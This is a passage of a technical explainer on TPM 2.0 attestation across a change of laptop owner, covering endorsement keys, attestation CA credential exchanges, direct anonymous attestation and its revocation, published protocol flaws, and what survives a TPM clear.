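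Either repair can also take away the storage seed, in which case the user needs her recovery key to read the disk, just as she would after a clear. But the old keys still exist on the removed hardware, whereas a clear would have destroyed them. A company that returns a faulty board under warranty may be sending away a TPM that still has its storage seed, so it should clear the TPM first. If the board won't start, the company can't do this, and the next best option is to revoke the laptop's network certificate.

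### A Dell machine that changed its key

Patch My PC's *Clearing the TPM on a Dell Device* (2025), a post on a software company's blog, describes an apparent exception to the rule that the endorsement key returns after a clear. The tester exported the identifying data that Windows Autopilot, Microsoft's service for setting up company computers, uses to register a machine, and decoded the public endorsement key from it. He then cleared the TPM from the firmware menu, repeated the export and decoding, and got a different key. A device identifier that Windows calculates partly from the key had also changed.

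HP and Lenovo machines kept both values in the same test.

The result comes from one Dell machine, and the post doesn't give its model, its TPM firmware version or the number of HP and Lenovo machines. Patch My PC attributes the problem to a subset of Dell machines with STMicroelectronics TPMs but describes only this one case. It leaves open whether the machine's firmware or the TPM is at fault, and suspects that the changed key explains an attestation error it had seen earlier.

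Dell, STMicroelectronics and Microsoft do not appear to have published an explanation. Dell's *Unable to Enroll Latitude or Precision in Microsoft Intune* covers a different symptom, an error message that TPM attestation has expired, which appears after users update the TPM's firmware to version 1.769.

The firmware menu is the most suspicious detail because a clear from the menu uses the platform authorization, which TPM2_ChangeEPS also needs. Dell's firmware could therefore have changed the seed during the clear, either as a deliberate full reset or by mistake. A clear from within Windows normally uses the lockout authorization, which can't change the endorsement seed. If someone repeated the test from Windows and the key stayed the same, the firmware would be the likely cause.

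A less alarming possibility is that the seed did not change and Windows derived the key from a different template after the clear. The certified key would then still be available. To check, the tester could derive a key from the default template and compare it with the key in the TPM's EK certificate. A company selling a batch of Dell laptops can clear one and run this check before clearing the rest.

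## How does a new owner get an attestation key certified through a certificate authority?

After the clear, the buyer's laptop has a genuine endorsement key and usually the manufacturer's certificate for it. Suppose her bank wants a signed report of the software the laptop is running. Her operating system creates an attestation key (AK) for this, because the endorsement key is unsuitable for signing the report, and asks a certificate authority to certify the AK. The authority, known as an attestation CA or privacy CA, must first verify that the AK is in the same TPM as the certified endorsement key.

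### Why the endorsement key doesn't sign reports

Signing everything with one key makes a machine easy to track. A tutorial from tpm2-software, the project behind tpm2-tools, describes a smart lock that relies on several companies for two-factor login, facial recognition and device logs. If the lock uses the same key with all of them, someone who combines their records can work out that the owner logs in with her face and what times of day she uses the lock.

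With an endorsement key, which survives a clear, the combined records could cover every owner the machine ever has.

Most endorsement keys can't sign. The standard ones are restricted decryption keys, which the TPM uses only on data in a few fixed formats with a built-in integrity check. Some TPMs have a signing endorsement key, and the Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) notes that it can certify an attestation key directly.

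The tpm2-software tutorial lists four ways to hide which machine signed a report:

- Every machine can use a copy of the same private key, but then one leak means replacing the key on all of them.
- The machines can use a group scheme such as direct anonymous attestation, in which many private keys share one public key.
- A machine can create a new AK for every report.
- A machine can create one AK for each party that checks its reports. This suits a bank, which needs to recognise a returning customer but has no need to know which TPM she has.

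A machine that creates its own AKs needs an authority to certify them. None of the four methods helps if the machine always connects from the same network address.

### From new key to certificate

Anyone who can create keys in a TPM can create an AK, so the key's existence proves nothing to an outsider. The buyer's laptop and the authority go through these steps:

1. The laptop's software has the TPM create a restricted signing key, typically beneath the endorsement key. The TPM returns the public part and an encrypted bundle.
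2. The laptop sends the authority the AK's public part and the EK certificate.
3. The authority checks the manufacturer's signature on the EK certificate and the AK's properties. It then picks a random secret and encrypts it in a form that only this TPM can open, and only while this AK is loaded. The library's command for this is TPM2_MakeCredential. The authority sends the result, called the challenge, to the laptop.
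4. The laptop loads both keys and passes the challenge to the TPM with the command TPM2_ActivateCredential. If everything matches, the TPM returns the secret.
5. The laptop sends the secret back.
6. The authority compares it with the original and issues a certificate for the AK.

The challenge refers to the AK by its name, which in a TPM is a calculated value:

name = hash algorithm's ID ‖ H(public part)

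The public part contains the public key and the list of what the key may do, so changing any property gives a different name. The laptop therefore can't get a key approved and then substitute a version with looser restrictions.

The Trusted Computing Group lets the certificate authority decide which properties an AK must have. A sensible authority requires the AK to be restricted, because the holder of an unrestricted signing key can forge a quote. It also requires the fixedTPM property, which means the key was created in one TPM and can't be duplicated. Without it, the owner could move the key into ordinary software after getting the certificate and sign anything.

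TPM2_MakeCredential uses no TPM secrets and needs no password. The Trusted Computing Group describes it as a convenience, and a certificate authority can do the same calculation on a server without a TPM.

TPM2_ActivateCredential needs authorization for both the attestation key and the endorsement key. The standard endorsement key's policy requires the endorsement hierarchy's password. If the seller set that password and never cleared the TPM, the buyer can't complete step 4 without it, even though the endorsement key and its certificate are intact. Clearing the TPM empties the password, and the buyer can then enrol without the seller's help.

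The authority can also use the exchange to deliver an encrypted certificate. A challenge has room for only a few dozen bytes, so its secret is the key that decrypts the certificate. Only the right TPM can recover that key, but the authority doesn't wait for a reply, so it never finds out whether the certificate was decrypted. In revision 148, the Trusted Computing Group rewrote its description of the exchange to present the challenge and reply as the more likely use.

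### Inside the challenge

The authority starts with a seed, a random value for this one challenge and unrelated to the TPM's primary seeds. It protects the seed with the public endorsement key:

encrypted seed = Encrypt(EK public key, seed, "IDENTITY")

With an RSA endorsement key, the authority encrypts the seed with ordinary public-key encryption, mixing the label IDENTITY into the padding. With an elliptic-curve key, the authority creates a one-time key pair and combines its private half with the public endorsement key to produce a shared value. The TPM computes the same value from its private endorsement key and the one-time public key. The authority and the TPM each derive the seed from that value and the label.

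From the seed, the authority derives an encryption key and encrypts the secret:

encryption key = KDFa(seed, "STORAGE", AK name)

ciphertext = Encrypt(encryption key, secret)

KDFa is the library's function for deriving key material from a secret and some labels. The encryption always starts from an initial value of zero. This would be risky if the authority reused a key, but every challenge has a new seed and therefore a new key.

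Finally, the authority derives an integrity key and computes an HMAC:

integrity key = KDFa(seed, "INTEGRITY")

tag = HMAC(integrity key, ciphertext ‖ AK name)

The challenge consists of the encrypted seed, the ciphertext and the tag. The TPM recovers the seed with its private endorsement key and recomputes the tag using the name of the loaded AK. It decrypts the secret only if the two tags match.

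| Part of the challenge | What it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Seed encrypted to the endorsement key | Another TPM, or a program imitating one, opens the challenge |
| Label IDENTITY | Someone passes off another kind of encrypted bundle as a challenge, or the reverse |
| AK name in the encryption key | The secret decrypts correctly for a different key |
| HMAC over the ciphertext | Someone alters the ciphertext without the TPM noticing |
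| AK name in the HMAC | The TPM starts decrypting although the wrong key is loaded |

The label is necessary because the TPM uses almost the same format, with the label DUPLICATE, to import a key from another machine. If someone passes an import bundle to TPM2_ActivateCredential, the TPM can't recover the right seed and the check fails.

One passage in the Trusted Computing Group's 2019 architecture mistakenly gives the label as INTEGRITY. Two other passages and the group's 2026 errata give it as IDENTITY. If a certificate authority used the wrong label, no correctly built TPM could open its challenges.

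Suppose a fraudster wants a certificate for a key he keeps in ordinary software, so that he can sign false quotes. He can easily get a genuine EK certificate, because it isn't secret. He sends it to the authority with his own public key and claims that the key is restricted and fixedTPM. But he can't recover the seed without the TPM that the certificate describes.

If he has that TPM in front of him, he can give it the challenge, but he must also load both the public and private parts of a key with the right name. That name covers the false claim of fixedTPM, and a TPM refuses to import a key with that property. If he drops the claim, he can import the key, but the authority should refuse to certify it. Some TPMs don't enforce these rules correctly because of flaws disclosed in 2026. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) recommends a replacement for the exchange.

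Even on a sound TPM, the exchange shows only that two keys are in the same TPM, not which machine contains it. A laptop with no TPM could forward the authority's challenge to a machine that has one, and the authority wouldn't notice. The platform certificate, which ties a TPM to a machine, is meant to prevent this.

### What the authority and the bank learn

The authority learns which endorsement key belongs with which attestation key, when the laptop enrolled and from what network address. It can't prove to anyone else that the two keys belong together, because it chose the secret itself and could have written the whole record of the exchange without a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group counts this as a privacy feature. But a company that buys the authority's records, or a thief who copies them, would probably believe them without proof.

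The authority may also learn which device is using which service, depending on how the service around it works. This happens in the example system that tpm2-software describes. A service provider creates a one-time token and gives it to the authority, which passes it to the device after a successful challenge. The device then shows the token to the provider, which learns only that the AK belongs to some registered device.

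The exchange has a mode that partly hides the laptop's endorsement key from the authority. The laptop sends its own EK certificate along with several from other genuine TPMs, and the authority encrypts the same secret to each TPM's key. The reply is the same whichever TPM decrypts the secret, so the authority learns only that the AK is in one of those TPMs. The Trusted Computing Group describes this mode but doesn't say where the laptop would get the other certificates. The mode depends on an honest authority, because a dishonest one could encrypt a different secret to each key and see which secret came back.

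The bank receives the AK certificate and the quotes that the AK signs. The documentation of the oauth2-passkey software library describes the rules for AK certificates in WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. The field for the holder's name must be empty, and an alternative name must give the TPM's manufacturer, model and version in the format used for EK certificates. A bank that receives such a certificate can tell what kind of TPM the buyer has but can't identify the individual TPM from it.

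The quotes reveal a little more, because each contains the TPM's clock, reset count and firmware version. If the laptop uses one AK with the bank and another with a shop, and the two compare quotes, clock readings that advance together would suggest that both AKs belong to the same machine.

A quote also contains a value called the signer's qualified name, which can connect an AK to its endorsement key:

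qualified name of AK = H(qualified name of parent ‖ AK name)

If the parent is the endorsement key, the bank can calculate this value for any endorsement key whose public part it has. If it also had the AK's full public part and a list of endorsement keys that included the right one, it could try each key until the result matched the quote. This would identify the endorsement key even though the certificate doesn't name it. Each try takes three hashes, so the bank could search a list of millions.

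The laptop can avoid this by deriving the AK directly from the endorsement seed, so the AK has no parent key. The drawback is that the same template will produce the same AK again after a clear, because the AK is now a primary key.

If the certificate authority and the bank share their records, they can link the buyer's account to her TPM without guessing. The authority's records connect the endorsement key to the attestation key (AK), and the bank's records connect the AK to her account. If the shop shares its records too, her purchases can also be linked to the TPM. Using separate AKs stops the bank and the shop from matching their records with each other, but it doesn't help once the authority takes part.

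Often they won't need to conspire, because one company does both jobs. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) distinguishes the verifier, which judges a machine's evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result, and the endorser, which vouches for properties that the evidence usually leaves out. The framework allows a single server or service to have several of these roles.

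### Privacy CAs and Microsoft's services

The term "privacy CA" is older than TPM 2.0. It referred to a trusted third party that would see the endorsement key once, issue a certificate for an identity key, and keep the link between the two keys secret. Microsoft's *1.1 Glossary* still uses this vocabulary. It defines an attestation identity key as one that can substitute for the endorsement key as the TPM's identity, and an attestation identity key certificate as one that a privacy CA issues.

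The exchange in TPM 1.2 worked much like the current one. The authority encrypted the certificate with a temporary key. It then encrypted the temporary key and a hash of the identity key with the TPM's public endorsement key. The TPM released the temporary key only if the hash matched.

TPM 1.2 required the TPM owner's password to create an identity key, but TPM 2.0 no longer requires it to create an attestation key. A TPM 1.2 identity key also couldn't sign an ordinary certificate request, because it could sign only data that the TPM itself had produced. A TPM 2.0 attestation key can sign one if the TPM hashes the request first and the request doesn't begin with the marker that the TPM uses for its own data.

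Microsoft supplies the most widely available examples of such authorities today. Companies can run one themselves on Windows Server. Microsoft's *TPM Key Attestation*, from the time of Windows Server 2012 R2, explains that certificate authorities previously had no cryptographic way to confirm that a requester's private key was in a TPM. The update let them check this and record it in the certificate. Microsoft's *1.3.2.2 Key Attestation* describes three ways in which a Windows Server authority can decide to trust a TPM:

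- It compares a hash of the public endorsement key, or of the AK, with a list that an administrator maintains.
- It checks that the EK or AK certificate leads back to an authority the administrator has approved.
- It takes the requesting machine's word for it.

A certificate authority that accepts a machine's request without verifying it has no evidence that the TPM is genuine, though this may be good enough on a network where the administrator set up every machine by hand.

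A Windows Server certificate authority certifies keys but doesn't provide privacy. The company already knows its own laptops, and the certificate normally identifies an employee or a machine. The TPM shows that nobody can copy the private key to another computer.

Microsoft also runs a certificate authority that issues AK certificates to Windows machines over the internet. Its sample script *EnrollAik.ps1* creates an AK and obtains a certificate for use with Azure Attestation, Microsoft's service for checking machines' reports. A customer who uses both the authority and the service relies on Microsoft to certify the key and to verify the reports.

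Other Microsoft services use AK certificates to recognise particular devices. Windows Autopilot must verify that a machine asking to join a company's network is the one the company registered. *tpm attestation what can possibly go wrong* (2019), a post by someone who helped design the process, explains that TPM attestation lets the machine prove this before anyone types a password. Intune, Microsoft's device management service, also relies on AK certificates when a machine enrols. Microsoft's listed reasons for this check failing include a missing AK certificate and a login token that doesn't match the device's key.

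Microsoft's certificate authority therefore has the structure of a privacy CA, because an outside company could accept its certificates without seeing an endorsement key. But Autopilot and Intune exist to identify devices, and when Microsoft is also the verifier, only its internal rules keep the two sets of records separate. In practice, these services certify keys and provide some privacy from outsiders as a side effect.

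### The same TPM enrols twice

Suppose the company that first owned the laptop enrolled its TPM with a certificate authority and received a certificate for an attestation key, AK 1. The company then sold the laptop, and someone cleared the TPM. The buyer now enrols the TPM with the same authority and receives a certificate for a new key, AK 2. Both AKs are ordinary keys.

| Record | Company's enrolment | Buyer's enrolment | Match? |
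| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsement key and EK certificate | From the factory | From the factory | Yes |
| Hash of the endorsement key on an administrator's list | Same value | Same value | Yes |
| AK public key and name | AK 1 | AK 2 | No |
| AK certificate | For AK 1 | For AK 2 | No |
| Secret in the challenge | Random | New random value | No |
| Clock and reset count in quotes | Counted from the last clear before the sale | Counted from zero again | No |
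| TPM firmware version in quotes | Version at the time | The same, unless someone upgraded it | Usually |

The authority can see that both AKs belong to one TPM, but it can't tell that the laptop has a new owner, because nothing in the messages identifies the TPM owner. The same owner could send a similar request after reinstalling Windows, or to get a second AK for another bank. To find out about a sale, the authority needs another source, such as the account the buyer logs in with.

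A bank that dealt with the company and now deals with the buyer sees two unrelated keys. A low reset count in the buyer's quotes might suggest a new or recently cleared TPM. The bank could learn that the two customers used the same laptop only from the authority's records or through the trick with the qualified name.

The clear also makes the company's old key, AK 1, unusable, although the company's earlier certificate for it may remain formally valid. Suppose the company asked for a certificate shortly before the sale and the authority's challenge arrived after the clear. The TPM still has the private endorsement key and could recover the seed. But it can't load AK 1, because the clear changed the endorsement proof, and it won't release the secret unless AK 1 is loaded.

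The Trusted Computing Group also permits software to derive an AK directly from the endorsement seed. If the company's software created AK 1 this way and the buyer's software uses the same template, AK 2 is the same key as AK 1. Its name and public key match in every record, so a bank could recognise the laptop across the sale without the authority's help. Software that creates AKs this way should put a random value in the template for each new owner.

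The authority's policy determines how it treats an endorsement key it has seen before. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that a verifier may store a TPM's firmware version in a database under its EK certificate. This is useful for maintenance, but the record carries over from one owner to the next. If the authority blocked the endorsement key because of something the company did, the buyer can't enrol either. If it allows only one AK certificate per endorsement key, she can't enrol until someone removes the old entry. An authority that expects to serve used machines needs a rule for handling a second request. The rule would most naturally depend on whether the owner is new, but the authority can't learn that from the TPM.

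## Can a TPM prove it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is?

An attestation CA can link every attestation key it certifies to a particular TPM. Camenisch (2007) objects in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* that the CA has to be online whenever a machine wants a new key certified, yet should be as secure as an ordinary certificate authority, which normally works offline.

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) avoids both problems. An organisation called the issuer checks the TPM once and gives the laptop a credential. The laptop can then prove to anyone that it has a credential from this issuer, without showing the credential or contacting the issuer again. The issuer and the bank can't work out which TPM was used, even if they pool their records.

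Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published the first such scheme, direct anonymous attestation (DAA), in 2004, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted it for TPM 1.2. It resembles a group signature, in which any member of a group can sign and outsiders learn only that some member did. Group signatures normally have a manager who can identify the signer, but DAA has none, so it needs other ways to deal with a TPM whose secret has leaked.

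### The 2004 scheme

In the original scheme the TPM has a secret number f, which it splits into two halves of 104 bits, f0 and f1. (The split lets the issuer work with smaller primes, which are quicker to find.) The issuer signs the two halves without seeing them. Its signature is the credential, three numbers A, e and v that satisfy this equation:

A^e · R0^f0 · R1^f1 · S^v = Z (mod n)

Here n is a 2048-bit RSA modulus, and R0, R1, S and Z are the rest of the issuer's public key. Calculating A requires taking an e-th root modulo n, which only the issuer can do because only it knows the prime factors of n. To use the credential, the laptop gives the bank a zero-knowledge proof that it knows numbers that satisfy the equation. The proof reveals nothing else about those numbers.

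The issuer must be sure that f is inside a genuine TPM, so it encrypts a random value with the TPM's public endorsement key. The TPM decrypts the value and returns a single hash of both that value and its own masked version of f. An attestation CA's challenge works on the same principle.

Because the TPM is a small chip, its designers left out the large amount of extra code needed to make the join safe to run with any number of machines at once. The issuer therefore has to take machines in batches of perhaps 20 or 30 and finish one batch before starting the next.

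TPM 2.0 replaced this arithmetic with elliptic curves, which are much faster. The TPM now does only a small core calculation, and software on the rest of the machine, called the host, can build several DAA schemes around it.

### Joining

The equations below follow *One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which proposed a repaired version of TPM 2.0's DAA. It uses power notation for curve calculations, so g^t means the point g added to itself t times, like d · G in the derivation of the endorsement key. Point(text) is a hash function that outputs a point on the curve.

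The scheme also needs a pairing, a function e that takes two points and obeys this rule:

e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^(a·b)

With a pairing, someone can check that two points contain matching secret exponents without knowing the exponents.

The issuer picks two secret numbers, x and y. It publishes X = g2^x and Y = g2^y, where g2 is a fixed point, and a proof that it knows x and y. The laptop's secret is k = t + h. The TPM creates t and never reveals it, and the host picks h at random. They join like this:

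1. The issuer sends a random number n, and both sides compute the point B = Point(0 ‖ n).
2. The TPM supplies B^t and its public key g^t, with a proof that both contain the same t. The issuer uses the endorsement key to confirm that g^t comes from a genuine TPM.
3. The host computes D = B^t · B^h, which equals B^k. It sends D to the issuer with a proof that it knows h.
4. The issuer computes A = B^(1/y) and C = (A · D)^x, and returns both.

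The points A, B, C and D are the credential. The host checks it with two pairing equations:

e(A, Y) = e(B, g2)

e(C, g2) = e(A · D, X)

The first holds only if B = A^y, and the second only if C = (A · D)^x. The issuer has now certified k without learning it, because nobody knows a practical way to calculate k from B and B^k on an ordinary computer.

### Signing

If the laptop showed the bank these four points, the issuer could recognise them. So before each signature the host picks a new random number r and raises every point to that power:

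A' = A^r, B' = B^r, C' = C^r, D' = D^r

The new points still pass both checks because r appears on both sides of each equation, but the issuer can't match them to the old ones.

The laptop must also prove that it knows k. It does this for D' and, at the same time, for a pseudonym N:

N = Point(1 ‖ basename)^k

The basename is text that the laptop and the bank agree on. In the steps below, J stands for Point(1 ‖ basename).

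1. The host calls TPM2_Commit. The TPM picks a random number w and returns B^w, J^w and J^t.
2. The host picks its own random number u. It computes R1 = (B^w · B^u)^r, R2 = J^w · J^u and N = J^t · J^h.
3. The TPM hashes the message together with A', B', C', D', N, R1 and R2. If the message is one it may sign, it approves the hash, c. (The full version also mixes in a random number from each side.)
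4. The host asks the TPM to sign c, and the TPM returns w + c·t. The host adds u + c·h, which gives s = (w + u) + c·k.

The number w hides t, and the TPM has to delete w after one use. If the TPM used the same w to answer two different hashes, c1 and c2, anyone with both answers, s1 and s2, could calculate t = (s1 − s2) / (c1 − c2).

The message can be a report that the TPM produced or the public part of an attestation key. In the second case, the DAA signature replaces the certificate from an attestation CA.

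### Verifying

The bank receives the four randomised points, N, c and s. It first rejects the signature if A' is the curve's neutral element, its equivalent of the number 1. Otherwise anyone could send four neutral elements and pass. It then checks the credential:

e(A', Y) = e(B', g2)

e(C', g2) = e(A' · D', X)

Next it recomputes the two values that went into the hash:

R1 = B'^s / D'^c

R2 = J^s / N^c

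If hashing these with the message and the other points gives c again, the signer knew k and used the same k in the credential and the pseudonym.

| TPM | Host |
| --- | --- |
| Creates t and keeps it secret | Picks h and stores it with the credential |
| Computes powers that involve t or w | Randomises the credential |
| Decides whether it may sign the message | Checks the issuer's pairing equations after joining |
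| Returns w + c·t | Adds its own share and assembles the signature |

The TPM never computes a pairing and doesn't store the credential. The host can't sign without the TPM, but the buyer's privacy depends on the host, which handles all communication and could attach a serial number to every message. Camenisch notes that if corrupted host software breaks anonymity, removing that software restores it.

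The laptop is anonymous only among the TPMs that joined with the same issuer. If a company runs its own issuer for forty laptops, the bank knows it is dealing with one of the forty. Some versions of DAA let the issuer certify other facts, such as the TPM's model or an expiry date, and let the laptop choose which to disclose. Each fact the laptop discloses shrinks the group within which it is anonymous.

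### Two verifiers, two visits each

The basename determines which signatures a verifier can link. A laptop that reuses a basename produces the same pseudonym again, but if the basenames differ, nobody without k can tell whether the two pseudonyms came from the same laptop.

A toy example replaces the curve with multiplication modulo 23 and gives the laptop the secret k = 7. If the bank's basename hashes to 2, the pseudonym is 13, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23.

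| Visit | Hash of the verifier's fixed basename | Pseudonym | Hash of a new basename | Pseudonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank, Monday | 2 | 13 | 8 | 12 |
| Bank, Friday | 2 | 13 | 18 | 6 |
| Shop, Monday | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Shop, Friday | 9 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

With fixed basenames, the bank sees 13 on both days and knows that the same customer came back. The shop sees 4 both times. Comparing records wouldn't show them that 13 and 4 belong to the same customer. (With numbers this small they could try every k, but a real curve has far too many possibilities.) With new basenames, even the bank can't link Monday's visit to Friday's. If the bank and the shop persuaded the laptop to use one basename for both, all four visits would show the same pseudonym, so the host should refuse a basename that belongs to somebody else.

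*Scrappy* (2023) describes a useful middle option, a protocol that ties the pseudonym to a time period supplied by the verifier. A website can then count a device's requests within one period but can't link them to that device's requests in another.

### Revoking a secret that somebody published

If an attacker opens a TPM, extracts its secret k and publishes it with the matching credential, verifiers can add k to a list. For each signature they receive, they raise the hash of the current basename to every k on the list and compare the results with the pseudonym. In the toy example, a shop with 7 on its list calculates 18^7, gets 6, and recognises the bank's Friday visitor even though the basename is new.

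In the 2004 scheme, anyone can check that a published credential is valid for the published secret, so nobody has to vouch for the list.

An attacker who wants to profit from the secret won't publish it, but could rent it out to a thousand people whose machines have no TPM. If every signature uses a new basename, the verifier can't tell their requests from those of a thousand laptops with genuine TPMs, and it can't put k on its list because it doesn't know k.

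A fixed basename limits the misuse of extracted secrets because every copy of a secret produces the same pseudonym. An attacker with n extracted secrets can appear as at most n customers under any one basename. The verifier might notice one customer making thousands of visits and block the pseudonym, but it has to guess how many visits are too many, and counting them requires linking each customer's visits, which takes some privacy from honest customers.

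Camenisch suggests a way to avoid this trade-off. The laptop first identifies itself under a long-term basename to a party that only counts requests. If the count looks normal, that party issues a one-time credential, which the laptop then uses at the service under a random basename.

### Revoking a signature

Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a relative of DAA that Brickell and Li developed and Intel adopted, allows a verifier to block a signer without knowing its secret. The verifier puts one of the signer's signatures on a revocation list. Everyone who signs afterward must prove that their own k did not produce any pseudonym on the list. Camenisch and colleagues do this by having the laptop pick a random number q for each entry and compute

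F = (Point(1 ‖ listed basename)^k / listed pseudonym)^q

If the laptop's k produced the listed pseudonym, the fraction and F both equal 1, and the verifier rejects the signature. Otherwise, F is a random-looking point that reveals nothing about k. The laptop must also prove that it used the same k here as in the rest of the signature.

This blocks all copies of an extracted secret at every verifier that uses the list, still without identifying the TPM. But someone first has to notice a suspicious signature, which may never happen if an attacker uses the secret sparingly. Signing also gets slower as the list grows, because each entry needs a separate proof made with the TPM's help. A list of a thousand entries adds a thousand exchanges with a slow chip to every signature.

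### When the laptop changes hands

In TPM 2.0, t is the private part of a key, so the general rules for keys determine what a clear does to it.

| How the company created its DAA key | After a clear |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary key in the storage or endorsement hierarchy | The TPM can't load it |
| Primary key in the storage hierarchy | The same template gives a different t |
| Primary key in the endorsement hierarchy | The same template gives the same t |

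In the first two cases the company's credential is useless, even if a copy is still on the disk. The buyer joins again and gets a new credential and new pseudonyms, so the bank treats her as a new customer.

In the third case the old credential could still work. If the scheme has no host share, the buyer's software might recreate t and appear at the bank under the company's old pseudonym. With a split secret, the software would also need the company's h, so deleting h protects both the company and the buyer.

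For TPM 1.2, the answer depends on whether the chip keeps f when its owner changes. In Camenisch's account, the TPM picks f at random during the join. But he also advises issuers to grant another credential to a TPM that returns with a pseudonym they have already accepted, which makes sense only if a TPM can keep f between joins. That doesn't settle whether f also survives a change of owner. If it does, the TPM can show the issuer the same pseudonym under the buyer as it did under the company.

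An issuer can recognise a returning TPM either way, because each join relies on the endorsement key, which survives a clear. The issuer can therefore refuse the buyer for something the company did, as an attestation CA can.

Barring someone is harder. If a shop puts a cheat's signature on the revocation list, the cheat can clear his TPM and join again with a new secret that passes every check against the list. The issuer recognizes the endorsement key but doesn't know that the TPM's earlier credential led to a revoked signature. To find out, it would have to match the D from the first join with the pseudonym on the list, and the scheme's privacy depends on that match being infeasible. The issuer can compute B^k, find the matching D in its records and bar the TPM only if someone publishes the old secret k.

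An issuer therefore lets revoked users back in if it gives every cleared TPM a new credential, but turns away honest buyers if it allows only one credential per endorsement key. As a compromise, it could put an expiry date in each credential and issue the next one only after that date. A buyer might then have to wait, and a revoked user could return only once per validity period.

### Flaws in TPM 2.0's version

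Researchers have found mistakes in DAA since its early years. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2012) found a privacy vulnerability in the RSA scheme that an attacker can exploit just by observing the messages, and proposed a fix. Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2016) found errors in the security proofs of several elliptic-curve schemes in *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited*.

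The most serious problem that Camenisch and colleagues addressed in 2017 was in TPM2_Commit, which accepted any point the host supplied. The host could send a point p, receive E = p^w, and have the TPM sign a hash c to obtain s = w + c·t. It could then calculate

p^t = (p^s / E)^(1/c)

So the TPM would raise any point p to the power of its secret t on request. By feeding each answer back in, the host could collect p^t, p^(t²), p^(t³) and so on, which makes t easier to find. On a 256-bit curve of the type DAA uses, the security could fall from 128 bits to 85.

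The same trick threatens the anonymity of old signatures. Malware that arrives on a laptop years later can take B' from a recorded signature, have the TPM compute B'^t and check whether the result matches the signature. A buyer could test the seller's old signatures the same way if nobody had cleared the TPM. The repair prevents this test only for signatures made without a basename. For the others, the buyer can ask the TPM for a new signature with the old basename and compare the pseudonyms. Clearing the TPM prevents both tests unless the DAA key can be recreated.

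In the repaired version, the TPM uses only its own fixed point or one it derives by hashing text. This restriction broke the existing way of issuing the kind of credentials described above, because the issuer chose A and computed B = A^y, and had no way to find a text that hashes to that B. Camenisch and colleagues reversed the order, so the issuer now starts from a hashed B and computes A = B^(1/y).

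The published proof that a host can't forge a signature without the TPM was also wrong, though this error doesn't show that forgery is possible. Other researchers had proposed that the TPM add a random number to each hash. This fixes the proof, but a dishonest TPM could hide its serial number in the supposedly random value. In the 2017 version, the TPM commits to its number before the host picks another, and the hash uses a combination of the two that neither side controls.

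Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2017) found that no DAA protocol, standardised or proposed, protected privacy if the TPM was subverted. The host's share h partly addresses this, because k stays random as long as the host is honest, whatever t the TPM picks.

None of these repairs needs a new TPM command. By 2017 the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of them and was reviewing the rest. TPMs that shipped earlier presumably keep the old behaviour unless their makers update the firmware.

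### Adoption

Many chips contain DAA. The 2016 paper counted millions of implementations, and *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2025) puts the number of chips with EPID in the billions. Intel built EPID into its chipsets and processors, recommended it for connected devices, and used it in SGX, a feature that runs code in an isolated part of the processor. These counts of chips don't show how many people have used the scheme to sign anonymously.

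The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passwordless login standards, published an elliptic-curve version called ECDAA. In 2023, *Scrappy* still described ECDAA as something for future FIDO devices, which suggests it had seen little or no deployment.

The IETF, the internet's main standards body, has also been slow. In *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture*, Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2026) fit the DAA issuer into the IETF's general model of attestation. They last revised the draft in March 2026, and it expired in September during the working group's final round of comments. Drafts lapse automatically after about six months, so the expiry doesn't mean the group rejected it.

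A likely reason for the weak demand is that organisations that run attestation services, such as Microsoft with Autopilot and Intune, often want to identify each device.

### Quantum computers

The standardised schemes are insecure against an attacker with a quantum computer because they depend on the difficulty of factoring or of computing discrete logarithms (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Such an attacker could forge signatures. The pseudonym N is a known point raised to the power k, so anyone who stores DAA signatures now and can compute discrete logarithms later will also be able to recover k and link every stored signature from that laptop. A quantum-resistant endorsement key would protect the TPM's identity during the join but not the signatures that follow.

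Quantum-resistant replacements for DAA have been impractically large. In *A Framework for Efficient Lattice based DAA*, Chen, El Kassem and colleagues reduced signatures to about 2 megabytes, at least a hundred times smaller than in earlier quantum-resistant attempts. The 2024 scheme avoids lattices and builds its credential from a hash-based signature. Chen, Hough and El Kassem proposed a more efficient lattice scheme in *Collaborative, Segregated NIZK (CoSNIZK) and More Efficient Lattice-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation*, but noted that every deployed version of DAA still used the older mathematics.

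Revocation by signature scales especially poorly in these schemes, because the zero-knowledge proof grows with the revocation list. In a paper accepted at Eurocrypt 2026, Jeudy and Sanders move most of the work for each entry out of that proof. Their scheme also remains secure if someone fills the list with malicious entries.

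## What can former owners and outside records still recognise after a clear?

Clearing the TPM destroys most of the keys the company used, whether it enrolled its laptop through a certificate authority or with DAA. Other people may still recognise the laptop, because its TPM can derive some of the old keys again and outside organisations keep certificates and registrations that no TPM command can delete.

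### Attestation keys that come back

After a clear, anyone who has the template for a primary attestation key (AK) in the endorsement hierarchy can recreate that key, but an ordinary AK is permanently lost. The textbook chapter *Hierarchies* notes that TPM 2.0, unlike TPM 1.2, allows a primary key in the endorsement hierarchy to sign.

A password on the primary AK doesn't keep the buyer out, because the TPM doesn't use the password to derive the key, so she can recreate the key with a new password. To keep her out, the company can supply secret data along with the template and then destroy that data, so nobody can derive the key again. Or it can rule out passwords in the template and require a policy that only the company can satisfy, such as a fresh signature from its server, so that the buyer could derive the key but not use it.

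In *Device Identity Attestation with tpm2-tools* (2020), a mailing-list thread, Dario Oliver of Intel compared ways for a server to identify a device. If the server relies on the endorsement key alone, it still recognises the device after the TPM is cleared and the disk is wiped, whoever owns it. If the server also requires a key that the owner created, the device can't prove its identity after a clear. Oliver considered this desirable for a device that changes hands.

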